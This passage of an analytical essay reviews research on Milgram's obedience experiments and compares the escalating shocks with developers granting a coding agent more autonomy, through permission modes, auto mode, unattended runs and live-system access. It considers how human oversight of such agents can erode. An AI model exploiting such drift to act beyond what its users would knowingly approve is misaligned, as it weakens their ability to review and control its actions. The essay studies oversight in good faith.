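| Fully believed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Had doubts | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Half of the full believers would have gone to the end, which is less than 65 per cent but far more than the one or two per cent that Milgram's students predicted.

Perry adds that most participants across the experiments were defiant, contrary to Milgram's claims. She is right that most were defiant, but the published results already showed this. *The Obedience Experiments* counts 265 obedient participants out of 636 across the versions in Milgram's book. Gibson warns against giving this total much weight, because Milgram designed some versions to reduce obedience.

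A more basic weakness of the questionnaire answers is that people gave them after the experiment. Someone who went to 450 volts has a strong motive to say he never believed the shocks were real, and someone who refused may prefer to say he did. Some participants may also have answered after learning from Milgram's later report that the shocks were fake.

Conversations recorded right after the sessions provide earlier testimony. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes a study of 91 of these conversations, in which most obedient participants justified continuing by saying that the learner wasn't really being harmed. But they also had a motive to excuse themselves, and some may have meant that the shocks were painful but safe, as the experimenter had told them.

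Even honest answers could mislead, because a person's belief can change during a session. One participant quoted by Russell said that at first he thought it might not be the learner yelling, and then became "kinda convinced" that it was. Others may instead have grown more confident with each shock that nothing terrible had happened, since the experimenter was still calm. If so, small steps would raise obedience by reassuring people, without making them more willing to hurt someone. A single answer afterwards can't show whether a person continued because he doubted that the learner was being hurt, or came to doubt it because he had continued.

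Russell and Robert Gregory defend Milgram differently, arguing that the experiment didn't require participants to believe the shocks were real, as long as they couldn't be certain that they were fake. In the version with friends, one man told the experimenter that he didn't believe the shocks were real. The experimenter suggested that in that case he might as well finish. The man replied, "I can't take that chance." On this view, anyone who continued because they merely suspected the shocks were fake was risking another person's safety.

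I think that argument would carry weight for people who were seriously unsure.

Milgram's claim was about people who thought they were causing severe pain. It is weaker for participants who were nearly sure that nobody was being hurt, because they took a small risk with someone's safety but did not knowingly torture him.

Participants' distress is better evidence that many of them took the shocks seriously. The philosopher Steven Patten pointed out in 1977 that if they had followed directions calmly, there would be good reason to think the deception had failed.

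The rates also varied between versions in ways that make sense if people cared about the learner. For instance, fewer people finished when he sat in the same room. Perry and her colleagues could reply that seeing the learner made the shocks more believable. That reply explains less well why only nine of 40 finished when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, since the machine and the cries were the same. Milgram reported that some of these people secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while telling the experimenter they were following instructions. They would have had little reason to do this if they had thought the machine was a fake.

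### How people resisted

Milgram divided his participants into an obedient group and a defiant group. Hollander (2015), in *The repertoire of resistance*, looked at what they did before they ended up in one group or the other. He used conversation analysis, a method that follows talk turn by turn, including pauses and laughter.

Hollander studied more than 100 participants and identified six ways of resisting, some of which obedient and defiant people shared, according to his university (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2015). Participants stalled by laughing uncomfortably, spoke to the learner, or raised the learner's complaints with the experimenter. The most direct way to resist was to try to stop.

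Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, reports that many participants, even obedient ones, stopped and refused for a time. Hollander counted about one in five of the obedient doing this, which would be five of the 26 who finished Experiment 5. The other obedient participants may have objected, but they did not try to leave.

Hollander and Maynard (2016) treat the session as a conversation between three people, in which the teacher has to deal with both the experimenter and the learner. This helps explain how someone could resist and still obey. A teacher who passed on the learner's complaint had done something for the learner without defying the experimenter. The experimenter then told the teacher to go on, and the next shock was only 15 volts stronger than the one he had just objected to. Objecting may sometimes have made it easier to continue, because the teacher could feel that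 he had spoken up. This is hard to check from the tapes, since people who objected also tended to care more.

### What happened to the memory test

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Kaposi and David Sumeghy analyzed 136 sessions, from four versions of the experiment close to the standard one, to check whether participants kept to the procedure that was supposed to justify the shocks. They divided the teacher's task for each shock into five steps and recorded a violation if he left out a step or did it in a way that made the test pointless.

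None of the obedient participants followed the whole procedure. They always pressed the switch, but on average they broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences. The most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming. He couldn't have heard it, so he was bound to fail and get another shock. The experimenter rarely corrected the participants.

Participants who eventually refused broke the rules less often than those who finished, in 30.6 per cent of the sequences they completed. But they also left before much of the part in which violations were common, which could explain the difference even if they were no more careful. If everybody broke the rules in 20 per cent of the first ten sequences and 60 per cent of the next 20, someone who finished would have broken them in 47 per cent of all sequences, and someone who left after 15 shocks in 33 per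 cent. Those figures are close to the real ones, although the two people behave identically while both are there. Comparing the two groups at the same switches would be fairer.

Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific setting broke down and left participants committing violence that the experiment no longer justified. They suggest that the experimenter's silence about rule violations helped trap participants in the situation. But the tapes don't show why participants broke the rules. A participant might have talked over the screams because he no longer cared about the test, or because he was panicking and wanted it to be over.

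The timing of the violations is more useful for the question of small steps. Violations were few while the learner was fairly quiet and became much more frequent once his protests grew stronger. The increase looks like a reaction to the learner, since the voltage had been rising evenly all along. But the violations stayed frequent after he fell silent near the end, even though there were no more screams to talk over.

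This could mean that people's earlier actions changed how they behaved afterwards, as Milgram's argument about commitment would predict. But the more careful participants may have left by then, and those who remained had little reason to run a memory test properly on a man who no longer answered.

In the recordings, many participants hesitated, complained or laughed nervously, and some tried to leave but let the experimenter talk them out of it. This fits poorly with the idea that people increased the shocks without noticing. If the small steps helped the experimenter, it may be because he only ever had to get the participant to press one more switch, which kept each dispute small. Researchers could use the tapes to check whether giving in wears people down, by following the same person from one objection to the next. If it does, the person's objections should become weaker each time the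 experimenter overrules them, even while the learner's protests grow stronger.

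## Were participants obeying, avoiding a confrontation or serving a cause?

Psychologists disagree about why so many participants at Yale continued with the experiment when they plainly hated it. Milgram thought they had handed responsibility for their actions to the experimenter. Social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think they had taken up the experimenter's scientific cause. Nestar Russell and R. Künstler think many of them dreaded refusing to his face. The harmless early shocks would have affected participants differently under each explanation, so the answer affects what we should expect of small steps elsewhere.

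### Handing over responsibility

Milgram suggested several explanations in his first articles. According to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, he settled on the agentic state only in his 1974 book, where he drew heavily on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of "the banality of evil". Arendt coined the phrase for Eichmann, whom she saw as a diligent bureaucrat more concerned with following orders than with their consequences.

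Milgram argued that people either direct their own actions and feel responsible for them, or enter the agentic state, in which they carry out an authority's wishes and feel that the authority is responsible. People in this state may still suffer. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's account, describe participants who knew they were doing serious harm and felt acute stress, but could not withdraw.

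After the sessions, Milgram's participants divided the responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, themselves and the learner, who had made the mistakes. The fully obedient participants gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, whereas someone in the agentic state should give him nearly all of it. Those who refused held themselves mainly responsible.

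The difference between the two groups fits Milgram's explanation, but holding the experimenter slightly more responsible is much weaker than seeing oneself as his instrument. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that participants gave these answers too late. Those who had just gone to the end had a chance to reflect and blame themselves, and may have felt quite differently while they sat at the machine and heard the prods.

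That's possible, but it leaves Milgram without any measurement of the agentic state when it was supposed to occur. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* raises a similar objection, and adds that Milgram's theory can't explain why others in the same situation refused. If a man's obedience is the only evidence that he was in the agentic state, that state doesn't explain why he obeyed.

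Later researchers have asked people about responsibility sooner after the act, with mixed results. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, cite a study in which people felt less in control of their actions when following a command than when acting on their own initiative. Their own results suggest the opposite.

Götz and his colleagues told volunteers that the study was about what destruction feels like. Each volunteer used an electric coffee grinder on some coffee beans, then a folded paper crane, and then seven live beetles, one at a time. A hidden second bottom in the grinder kept the beetles safe. If someone objected, the experimenter's first answer was "Follow my instructions. I am responsible."

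In the second of two experiments, the volunteers also rated how responsible they felt after each task. Milgram's theory predicts that those who obeyed would feel less responsible for the beetles, but they reported feeling more responsible and more in control of their actions. This is evidence against the agentic state, though Grzyb and Dolinski could object that these ratings also came after the act, even if only moments after. And many people who would take responsibility for harming a beetle might find it unbearable to take responsibility for harming a man.

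### Does an order work better than a request?

If Milgram's participants had become instruments of the experimenter's will, a clear order should have worked better on them than a polite request. But the only one of the four prods that is plainly an order, "You have no other choice, you must go on", almost never worked.

Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) analysed what people said in Burger's partial replication and how they responded to the prods. Everyone who heard the fourth prod refused. In *Shock Treatment*, the restaging with 14 professional actors, ten heard the fourth prod. One replied, "Everybody's got a choice, mate," and nine of the ten stopped at once.

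These results are weaker evidence about the prods' wording than they seem, because people hear the fourth prod only after resisting the other three. Suppose 20 people hesitate, and ten of them would give in to any prod while the other ten would give in to none. The first prod would then work half the time and the fourth would never work, even if the wording made no difference.

Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney got around this problem in 2014 by giving different people different prods. Participants did an online task that asked them to attribute negative qualities to groups, in 30 graded steps. The fourth prod was again the least effective. Grzyb and Dolinski object that nobody in this study faced a moral dilemma, hurt anyone or felt real pressure from an authority. They are right that it doesn't show how people behave when a man is screaming in the next room. But the study was meant to separate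 the wording of the prods from their order, and it did that better than any recording from Yale could.

Haslam and Reicher think orders fail because they turn the experimenter from the teacher's partner into his opponent. When the experimenter makes a request, or gives a reason such as "The experiment requires that you continue", he treats the teacher as a partner in the research.

Grzyb and Dolinski defend the agentic state in two ways. First, even a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, so it isn't surprising that "Please continue" worked on people who saw themselves as subordinates. Second, the fourth prod contradicted an earlier promise that participants could withdraw at any time. This second point fits the modern replications well, since Grzyb and Dolinski told their participants at least three times that they could leave. It fits Milgram's Yale study less well,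 because the promise he described in 1963 concerned only the money.

Participants readily obeyed the original order to raise the shocks, though they rebelled when the experimenter told them, in the fourth prod, that they had no choice. In the remote version, until the learner pounded on the wall, everyone followed the opening instruction to go up one level at each mistake. In a synthesis of Milgram's versions by Nick Haslam and colleagues, removing the instruction to give higher shocks reduced obedience more than any other change.

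### Serving science

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people who do harm for an authority generally know what they are doing and believe it is right. They call this engaged followership. Applied to Milgram, it means that the teacher heard two voices, one telling him to go on and one begging him to stop. He identified to some degree with both men, with the experimenter as a representative of science and with the learner as an ordinary member of the community. What he did depended on

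relative identification = identification with the experimenter − identification with the learner.

The higher this number, the further up the panel he should go.

Milgram never measured identification, so Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, described versions of his experiment to present-day observers and asked how strongly each would make a participant identify with the experimenter and with the learner. More of Milgram's participants had gone to 450 volts in the versions where observers expected strong identification with the experimenter, and fewer had where they expected strong identification with the learner.

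The observers included experts in social psychology, who must have known Milgram's famous results and could have worked backwards from them. Even observers who had never heard of Milgram would have been guessing how participants felt 50 years earlier. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* reports that Reicher and his colleagues acknowledged the method was unorthodox. A more direct test would recreate the experiment and vary how much participants identify with each man, but that raises serious ethical problems.

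Grzyb and Dolinski think the ratings contradict the theory. The experts estimated that participants in Experiment 5 would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet that experiment had one of Milgram's highest rates of obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski give the rate as 62.5 per cent, a mistake that doesn't affect their argument. The correct figure is 65 per cent (26 of 40), as both *Shock Treatment* and Scientific American's *Culture of Shock* report.

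A single version of the experiment that doesn't fit can't cancel a correlation across all the versions. But the objection does weaken a simple form of the theory, in which people follow whichever man they identify with more. The results from the actors in *Shock Treatment* also count against this form. After the session, they rated their identification with the learner at 7.04 out of 10 on average and with the experimenter at 6.64, yet all of them had gone to at least 195 volts. Something besides identification must have favoured the experimenter, such as his being in charge or being in the room with them.

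Haslam and Reicher ran the restaging with the filmmaker Kathryn Millard partly to test their theory. Actors who identified more with the experimenter relative to the learner tended to give a higher maximum shock (a correlation of .56). With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .04 to .84. Taken separately, identification with the learner predicted lower shocks (−.59), while identification with the experimenter had a weaker and statistically non-significant link with higher ones (.36). The clearer result is therefore that people who felt closer to the learner stopped sooner, which most theories of obedience would predict. The actors also gave their ratings afterwards, when one whose character had gone to 450 volts might have decided that the character must have believed in the research.

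### The letters and the interviews

Some of Haslam and Reicher's best evidence is what participants wrote after the experiment. *'Happy to have been of service'* (2015) examines reactions kept in Box 44 of the Yale archive. The paper points out that many participants were happy to have taken part, whereas earlier writers had debated whether they were distressed. It attributes their happiness to the experimenter's success in convincing them that they were contributing to something worthwhile. One participant wrote, "Continue your experiments by all means as long as good can come of them."

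The letters show that people could come to see their actions as a service to science. But Milgram had praised their contribution in the meantime, so the letters don't show that they gave the shocks for that reason. Haslam and Reicher themselves say that this praise protected participants from doubts about what they had done. It could just as well have supplied a motive that few of them had felt during the experiment. Grzyb and Dolinski add that a scientific purpose is convenient to remember for someone who needs to protect their self-esteem.

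Participants gave different reasons in the interviews recorded straight after the sessions. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied these interviews in 2017 and found that many people said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Relatively few said they had continued out of commitment to him or to science.

Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that the interviewer's questions put participants on the defensive, as if they had behaved badly, and, unlike the later questionnaires, didn't invite them to talk about the value of science. They also argued that trusting the experimenter can itself be a sign of identifying with him.

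The first reply is reasonable, but it means neither source is neutral, because the interviews prompted excuses and the questionnaires prompted talk about science.

The second reply makes engaged followership too broad. We trust pilots and dentists without sharing a cause with them. This kind of trust also leads to a different belief about the shocks. An engaged follower thinks he is hurting the learner and that the research is worth it, whereas someone who trusts the experimenter thinks the learner will be all right. If both count as engaged followership, it is hard to think of anything a participant could have told the interviewer that would count against the theory.

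Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, answered that engaged followership is one of several explanations the recordings support. That seems right, since 26 people could all press the last switch for different reasons. In a later book, *Morality in the making of sense and self*, they describe the participant's problem as a conflict between a moral duty to the learner and an institutional duty to the experimenter. A person can feel bound by a role he has accepted without caring much about its purpose.

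### What happens when the cause changes?

The letters and interviews both depend on people explaining themselves, so it is more informative to change the purpose of an experiment and see whether people behave differently.

In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues told some online participants that the research would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. They assumed that neuroscience would seem more like real science. In the first two studies, but not the third, people in the neuroscience group completed more trials of an unpleasant task.

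Caspar's 2021 experiment with real shocks gives the theory stronger support, since far fewer people disobeyed when she gave them a scientific purpose. But besides inspiring people, a purpose can lead them to think that someone competent has considered whether the shocks are necessary, which would encourage obedience in people who merely trust the experimenter.

*Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) compared obedience between participants who believed they were taking part in scientific research and those who believed it was marketing research. The researchers recruited people online, replaced the large shock generator with a small device connected to a computer, and ran sessions inside and outside a university. Neither the purpose nor the place made a significant difference to obedience.

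This is further evidence against engaged followership, as Grzyb and Dolinski argue, but it is not very strong. In their laboratory's shortened procedure, nearly everybody obeys up to 150 volts whatever the experimenters change, so the experiment had little chance of detecting the effect of a less inspiring cause. The cause may also matter more at higher voltages, where people need a better reason to continue.

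Milgram's change of setting doesn't settle the matter either. Haslam and Reicher point out that obedience fell, as their theory predicts, when he moved the experiment from Yale to commercial premises. It fell from 26 of 40 participants to 19 of 40, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time if the setting made no difference.

Other evidence makes it hard to see participants as devoted to the research. Petrova reports that those who obeyed to the end often broke the rules of the memory test, such as by reading out a question while the learner was screaming. Someone who cared about the results would have wanted the learner to hear the question. These participants also kept pressing the switch correctly while neglecting the test that gave the shocks a scientific purpose, which makes it less likely that they believed in the research but were too panicked to do it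 well.

Grzyb and Dolinski also argue that participants' distress, and their need for prods, contradict engaged followership. This objection is weaker, because Haslam and Reicher never claimed that participants were enthusiastic throughout. They say participants identified with both the experimenter and the learner, and were anguished at having to choose between them. The beetle experiment more directly tests what the theory predicts about feelings. Götz and colleagues reasoned that if people obey because they identify with the research, their bad feelings should give way to good ones, especially once the task is over. But those who obeyed felt less pleasure and more agitation after the beetle task than after the tasks with coffee beans or a paper crane.

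Grzyb and Dolinski say their own teaching experiment shows another difficulty with the theory. A participant who teaches the learner before testing him is more involved in the research, which should raise obedience, but also gets to know the learner, which should lower it. The theory would have fitted either result, so to make a prediction, Haslam and Reicher would have to measure participants' identification with both the research and the learner before the first shock.

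### Refusing to the experimenter's face

Milgram wrote that participants were afraid of appearing "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off. Building on this, Russell and Künstler argue that many people continued more because they couldn't face a clash with the experimenter than because they accepted his authority. Russell has also argued that Milgram's design closed off the usual ways of escaping an unpleasant situation.

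Künstler (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Purloined Letter*, divided the versions of the experiment according to whether a participant had to start an open clash to stop. Grzyb and Dolinski, who call the idea promising, report that an average of 54.61 per cent of participants went to the end where stopping required a clash, compared with 11.25 per cent where it didn't.

This is a large difference, but the two groups of versions also differed in other ways. Participants could stop without a confrontation mainly when the experimenter had left or had never asked for higher shocks. *Meta-Milgram* counts both as separate influences on obedience, so either could account for part of the gap.

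Teachers who chose the shock level themselves, for example, had nobody to defy, no order to obey and no reason to think that science needed strong shocks, so all three accounts predict that few of them would go to 450 volts. Künstler was also sorting versions of the experiment whose results had been public for decades, which makes it easier to divide them in a way that suits the theory.

Fear of a clash also can't explain why obedience differed between versions in which people had to confront the same experimenter. Obedience fell when the learner was a friend or relative, and when teachers had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. Refusing was presumably just as awkward in those versions, but people had a stronger reason to do it. According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), Doliński and Grzyb found that people obey more when the experimenter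 is physically close and less when the learner is. They see participants as having to choose between hurting the learner and disappointing the experimenter, when they want to avoid both.

The best evidence for this account comes from the teachers in the telephone version who secretly gave weaker shocks and lied to the experimenter about it. They clearly found it easier to lie to him than to say no. They weren't serving science, since false data would ruin the experiment, and they weren't his instruments, because they acted on their own judgement. We don't know whether everyone who obeyed in his presence also found it hard to say no to him.

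The beetle experiment fits this account too. In its first part, 22 of 23 people destroyed the beetles when the experimenter told them to. When he added that the decision was theirs, only seven of 22 did. He was in the room and wanted the same thing both times, but once he had said that people could decide, they could refuse without defying him.

His reminder changed behaviour before any argument began. Nineteen of the 23 people in the first group never needed a prod, so the experimenter didn't have to wear down their objections. In the other group, 17 of 22 objected strongly enough to hear both prods. Many in the first group probably disliked the task too and kept quiet. But an experimenter who says "the decision is yours" also gives responsibility back to the participant, which should reduce obedience according to Milgram's theory.

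### What each account predicts about small steps

All three accounts can explain why a person obeys without appealing to small steps, but each suggests a different way a harmless start could make later shocks easier to give.

| Account | What the early shocks might do | What should cancel their effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | Get the teacher used to following instructions before they become hard to follow | Making him feel responsible for each shock |
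| Engaged followership | Make him feel like a partner in the research | Giving him a purpose he doesn't care about |
| Fear of confrontation | Leave him without a polite reason to stop | Letting him stop without facing the experimenter |

If Milgram was right, participants get into the habit of leaving decisions to the experimenter during the harmless early shocks, when there is little to decide. They remain aware of the voltage, but by the time the learner protests, they no longer ask whether they should give the next shock. On this account, the size of the next step should matter little. A teacher who has given nine shocks, all at 15 volts, should be nearly as willing to jump to 150 volts as one who has worked up to it gradually.

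On Haslam and Reicher's account, the early shocks could build commitment, because the teacher has done something for the research and wants it to succeed. But as the shocks continue, each cry also gives the teacher a reason to identify more with the learner, so small steps might even reduce obedience compared with a single strong shock. We can't tell from the theory which effect should be larger. The theory does imply that someone who cares about the research could agree to start with a large shock if the experimenter gave a good scientific reason.

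The role of small steps is more obvious if participants were trying to avoid awkwardness. Someone asked to give 450 volts at the outset has an excellent excuse for refusing, and the experimenter could hardly act surprised. After cooperating ten times without complaint, a teacher who wants to stop has to suggest that the experimenter is doing something wrong and explain why he went along with it until now. This resembles Milgram's argument that people continue in order to justify what they have done, but here the teacher is worried about how he looks to the experimenter rather than to himself.

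To test whether small steps increase obedience by making refusal awkward, an experimenter could give half the participants a button that ends the session immediately, without their having to speak to anyone. Within each half, some people would work up to 150 volts and others would start there. If awkwardness explains the effect, small steps should raise obedience among people without the button and make little difference among those who have it. If small steps raise obedience equally in both groups, awkwardness isn't the reason. Similar comparisons, with reminders of responsibility or with a dull commercial purpose, would test the other two accounts.

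Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, but the beetle study unintentionally came close. All 45 participants started with harmless tasks. They all ground the coffee beans, and all but one destroyed the paper crane. Even so, 15 of the 22 who heard that the decision was theirs then spared the beetles. *Kill the bugs or defy the experimenter* (University of Regensburg, 2023) suggests that people stay committed to what they first agreed to do. But both groups had agreed to take part and had done the harmless tasks, so any such commitment was not enough to make most people go on once they could refuse without a clash. It may still have helped keep people going in the group that simply received instructions. To find out, Götz and his colleagues would have had to ask some people to start with the beetles.

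## How far does approving AI autonomy resemble the shock series?

Users often give an AI agent more freedom a little at a time, which looks something like pressing one switch after another at Yale. An argument from this likeness would run:

1. When the experimenter raised his demands in small steps, most people in Milgram's best-known versions went much further than anyone had predicted.
2. The small steps caused part of this obedience.
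3. People also grant AI autonomy in small steps.
4. Approving AI autonomy shares the features that made small steps work at Yale.
5. So people will approve levels of AI autonomy that they would have refused if asked for them at once.

Milgram's results support the claim about how far people went, but there is much weaker support for the claim that small steps were part of the cause. The most direct test doesn't seem to have found an effect, though it could easily have missed a modest one. This makes the fourth premise hard to check, because nobody knows which features of the experiment, if any, made small steps increase obedience. But we can ask whether people grant autonomy in small steps, and whether the two situations share the features that seem to have affected obedience in general.

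People can have good reason to approve autonomy they would have refused at the start. A hospital, for example, lets a surgeon operate alone after years of supervision, though it would have refused on her first day. The worry would be drift, where people approve more than they would have accepted at once, but haven't learnt enough in the meantime to justify it.

Some writers who apply Milgram to AI focus on obedience rather than small steps. In *Authoritarianism and the Agentic State (and Andor)*, Watters tentatively connects AI agents with Milgram's agentic state and asks whether users control these tools or surrender to them. In the Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity*, Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, worries that people cede control to automation once it becomes too complex for them to understand. Neither argues that a gradual series of approvals would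 take people further than one large request.

### A coding agent gains autonomy

Suppose a developer maintains the software behind an online shop and starts using a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code. The table shows five levels of autonomy she gives it, in order.

| Level | What the developer does to allow it | What changes | Small effort, large consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | Copies the code she wants | Nothing runs unless she runs it | No |
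| Edits approved one by one | Answers a prompt for each edit | The agent changes files, but she can check each change first | No |
| Automatic approval | Presses a key or picks an option once | The agent edits files and runs commands without asking her | Yes |
| Unattended runs | Leaves her desk | Nobody is there to interrupt a mistake | Yes |
| Access to live systems | Adds a password to a settings file | Mistakes can reach real orders and customers | Yes |

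The developer is invented, but a real one could grant an agent more autonomy with as little effort. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, one keypress switches from manual mode to a mode in which the agent can edit files, and move or delete them in the project folder, without asking. When the agent asks to run a command, the prompt can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. The developer can therefore approve one command, or stop reviewing most of them, from the same menu.

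The developer may reach the last level without making a separate decision. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security organisation, warns that an agent with automatic approval works with the developer's full permissions. If her account can change the shop's live database, the agent may be able to do so as soon as she stops reviewing its commands. Claude Code's auto mode blocks some such actions by default, including putting new code into live use, but Anthropic says the mode doesn't guarantee safety.

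In Milgram's experiments at Yale, every switch took the same effort and raised the shock by 15 volts, and the voltage was printed beside it. A developer giving an AI agent more autonomy does less work as the consequences grow, and nothing on her screen measures those consequences. No step looks large if she judges it by the effort it takes. But automatic approval and access to live systems greatly expand what the agent could do, and a person who judges by that and refuses big jumps should refuse them. So it isn't clear that approving autonomy is a series of small steps in the way the shocks were.

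She also makes fewer decisions as she gives the agent more autonomy. If the agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon, she answers up to 200 prompts in manual mode, and perhaps none once she has turned on automatic approval with one keypress. The agent then carries on if she does nothing, whereas the shocks at Yale stopped unless the teacher pressed the next switch himself. Milgram's machine would have been similar if, after the tenth switch, it had kept giving stronger shocks by itself until the teacher stepped in.

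A developer can leave an agent's autonomy at the same level after each task, whereas Milgram's procedure required the teacher to raise the shock after each wrong answer, from 150 volts to 165, for example. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it described the mode as a middle path between approving every edit and command and skipping the checks altogether. Some developers were already skipping them, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) advises against outside isolated environments. If small steps take people further, this middle level could lead more developers to remove all checks eventually, but it could also be a level they are happy to stay at.

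Some evidence suggests that organisations move up gradually. Dan Shapiro, who proposed a scale of AI-assisted programming, says in a passage quoted in *The Five Levels* that he has seen dozens of companies go through the same tiers. That is one man's impression, and he was describing companies he had watched struggle with the technology. Individual users may skip the series. Claude Code now normally starts interactive sessions in auto mode, so a new user can begin with an agent that rarely asks for approval. Earlier approvals can't have led her to accept that setting.

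### What a good record shows

If the agent's first 300 edits are good, the developer also has a reason to trust it with the next one. A teacher who had given 195 volts had little reason, apart from the experimenter's calm, to think that 210 would be harmless.

Her evidence is weaker than it may feel, however. Suppose each action carries the same independent chance p of a serious mistake. The largest p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of 300 actions without one is given by

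(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

A perfect record over 300 actions therefore can't rule out an average of one mistake per hundred actions. At that rate, an unattended run of 200 actions would have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The true rate could be far lower, but she doesn't know that yet. Her record comes from editing files, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a database of customers' orders. And if she approved many of the edits without reading them, she may have missed mistakes.

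The same decision to give an AI more autonomy can be reasonable trust or drift, depending on what the person approving it has checked. In Milgram's experiment, by contrast, nothing about the earlier shocks could justify giving a 300-volt one.

### Feature by feature

The table compares the developer's situation with the standard version at Yale. The last column gives the likely effect of each difference on drift, if the other features stayed the same.

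| Feature | At Yale | With the coding agent | Drift compared with Yale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | An experimenter who gives orders | The agent, the product's menus, sometimes an employer | Less likely, unless the employer insists |
| Acting or permitting | The teacher presses the switch | The developer lets the agent act | More likely |
| Harm | Seems certain, and the learner cries out | Uncertain, and often silent | More likely |
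| Time between steps | About a minute | Seconds between prompts, perhaps months between levels | Unknown |
| Consulting others | No chance to | Usually possible | Less likely |
| Number of approvers | One | One or several | Unknown |
| Benefit to the approver | None from a stronger shock | Saves time and interruptions | More likely |
| Reversing a step | Impossible once the shock is given | Easy for settings and most code, not for all damage | Unknown |
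| End point | Printed on the panel | No agreed last level | Unknown |

Who asks for approval probably matters a great deal, because obedience fell sharply when nobody ordered higher shocks. A permission prompt isn't an order, and the developer can say no without offending anyone. In one of Milgram's versions, listed by Haslam and colleagues, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner urged him to go on. None of the 20 participants went to 450 volts. An agent that asks for access the employer has forbidden is rather like that learner. If the employer wants everyone to use agents and finish faster, the developer's position is closer to the teacher's in the standard version.

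A polite request can still be harmful. Robbins remarks in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that participants did what the experimenter said unless he gave an order. But the experimenter would not accept a first refusal, whereas a user who declines an approval prompt can usually get on with her work.

Permitting an action seems easier than performing it. At Yale, nearly everyone kept helping to the end when another person pressed the switches. A newer experiment with machines gives this some support. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article on the management site People Managing People, describes how people became less honest in a die-rolling task when they delegated it to a machine. Honesty fell by about 20 points even when they had to write the machine's rules themselves. They could earn at most 60 cents and stood to gain from the cheating, so their situation differs from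 that of a developer who hopes her agent will do no damage.

An AI agent can do harm without producing the kind of signal that got people to stop at Yale. If it deletes a record, the developer who approved its access may not find out until long afterward. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake by an agent can cascade through the systems it works on. But most of an agent's actions harm nobody, so the developer usually has less reason to stop than a teacher who had just heard a scream.

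With weeks or months between levels, the developer has time to think, which Milgram's participants lacked, but she may also forget what she would have refused at the start. The pooled foot-in-the-door studies found that the delay between requests made no difference, but they didn't cover a case like this. Within a working session, the prompts come at least as fast as the shocks did, often while she is busy with something else.

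**Colleagues** can encourage or discourage approval, but Milgram's results suggest that objections have more effect than encouragement. When two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey, 29 of 40 went to the end, only slightly more than the 25 who did so without them. When two fellow teachers refused to continue, only four did. In Burger's study a single refusal made little difference, so one doubtful colleague may not be enough to stop someone from approving more autonomy.

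**Several approvers** are safer than one only if each of them checks. Suppose a careful reviewer would spot a dangerous request half the time. Three such reviewers working independently would catch it 88 per cent of the time. But if each relies on the others and spots it only 15 per cent of the time, the three together would catch it 39 per cent of the time, less often than one careful reviewer. An organisation can also give one person a veto. In Claude Code, for example, administrators can turn off auto mode for everyone.

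People who give an AI more autonomy benefit from it, whereas the teacher at Yale gained nothing from the next shock and had already been paid. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes on Anthropic's site that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic has an interest in saying so because it sells the product, but developers plainly save time by not approving everything. That benefit makes it more tempting to grant too much autonomy. It also means that a rise in autonomy can be explained without social psychology, since people may grant more because they find it useful.

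**Reversing a step** is often easy. In Claude Code, a developer can return from auto mode to manual mode with one keypress, and Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* notes that software teams keep a history of their code and can undo harmful edits. This helps the developer back out, but it may also make her more willing to agree to more autonomy, since she can tell herself that she'll switch back if anything goes wrong. Switching back can't undo some harms, such as the leak of a customer's address.

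People have tried to list the levels of AI autonomy up to an **end point**, as Milgram's panel listed the shocks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Shapiro's scale, which Willison (2026) summarises on his blog, runs from "spicy autocomplete" to a "dark software factory". A user who knows such a scale can decide in advance where to stop, but her product's menu may show only the next available setting. Milgram never tried hiding the end of the panel, so it is unknown whether that would have raised obedience at Yale.

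Nobody has measured how large an effect each of these differences has outside the laboratory, so we can't simply add them up. But they make it too crude to treat the two situations as alike. An agent that silently does useful work lacks the experimenter's authority, which pressed people to continue, but it also lacks the learner's protests, which gave them a reason to stop.

### When a robot gives the orders

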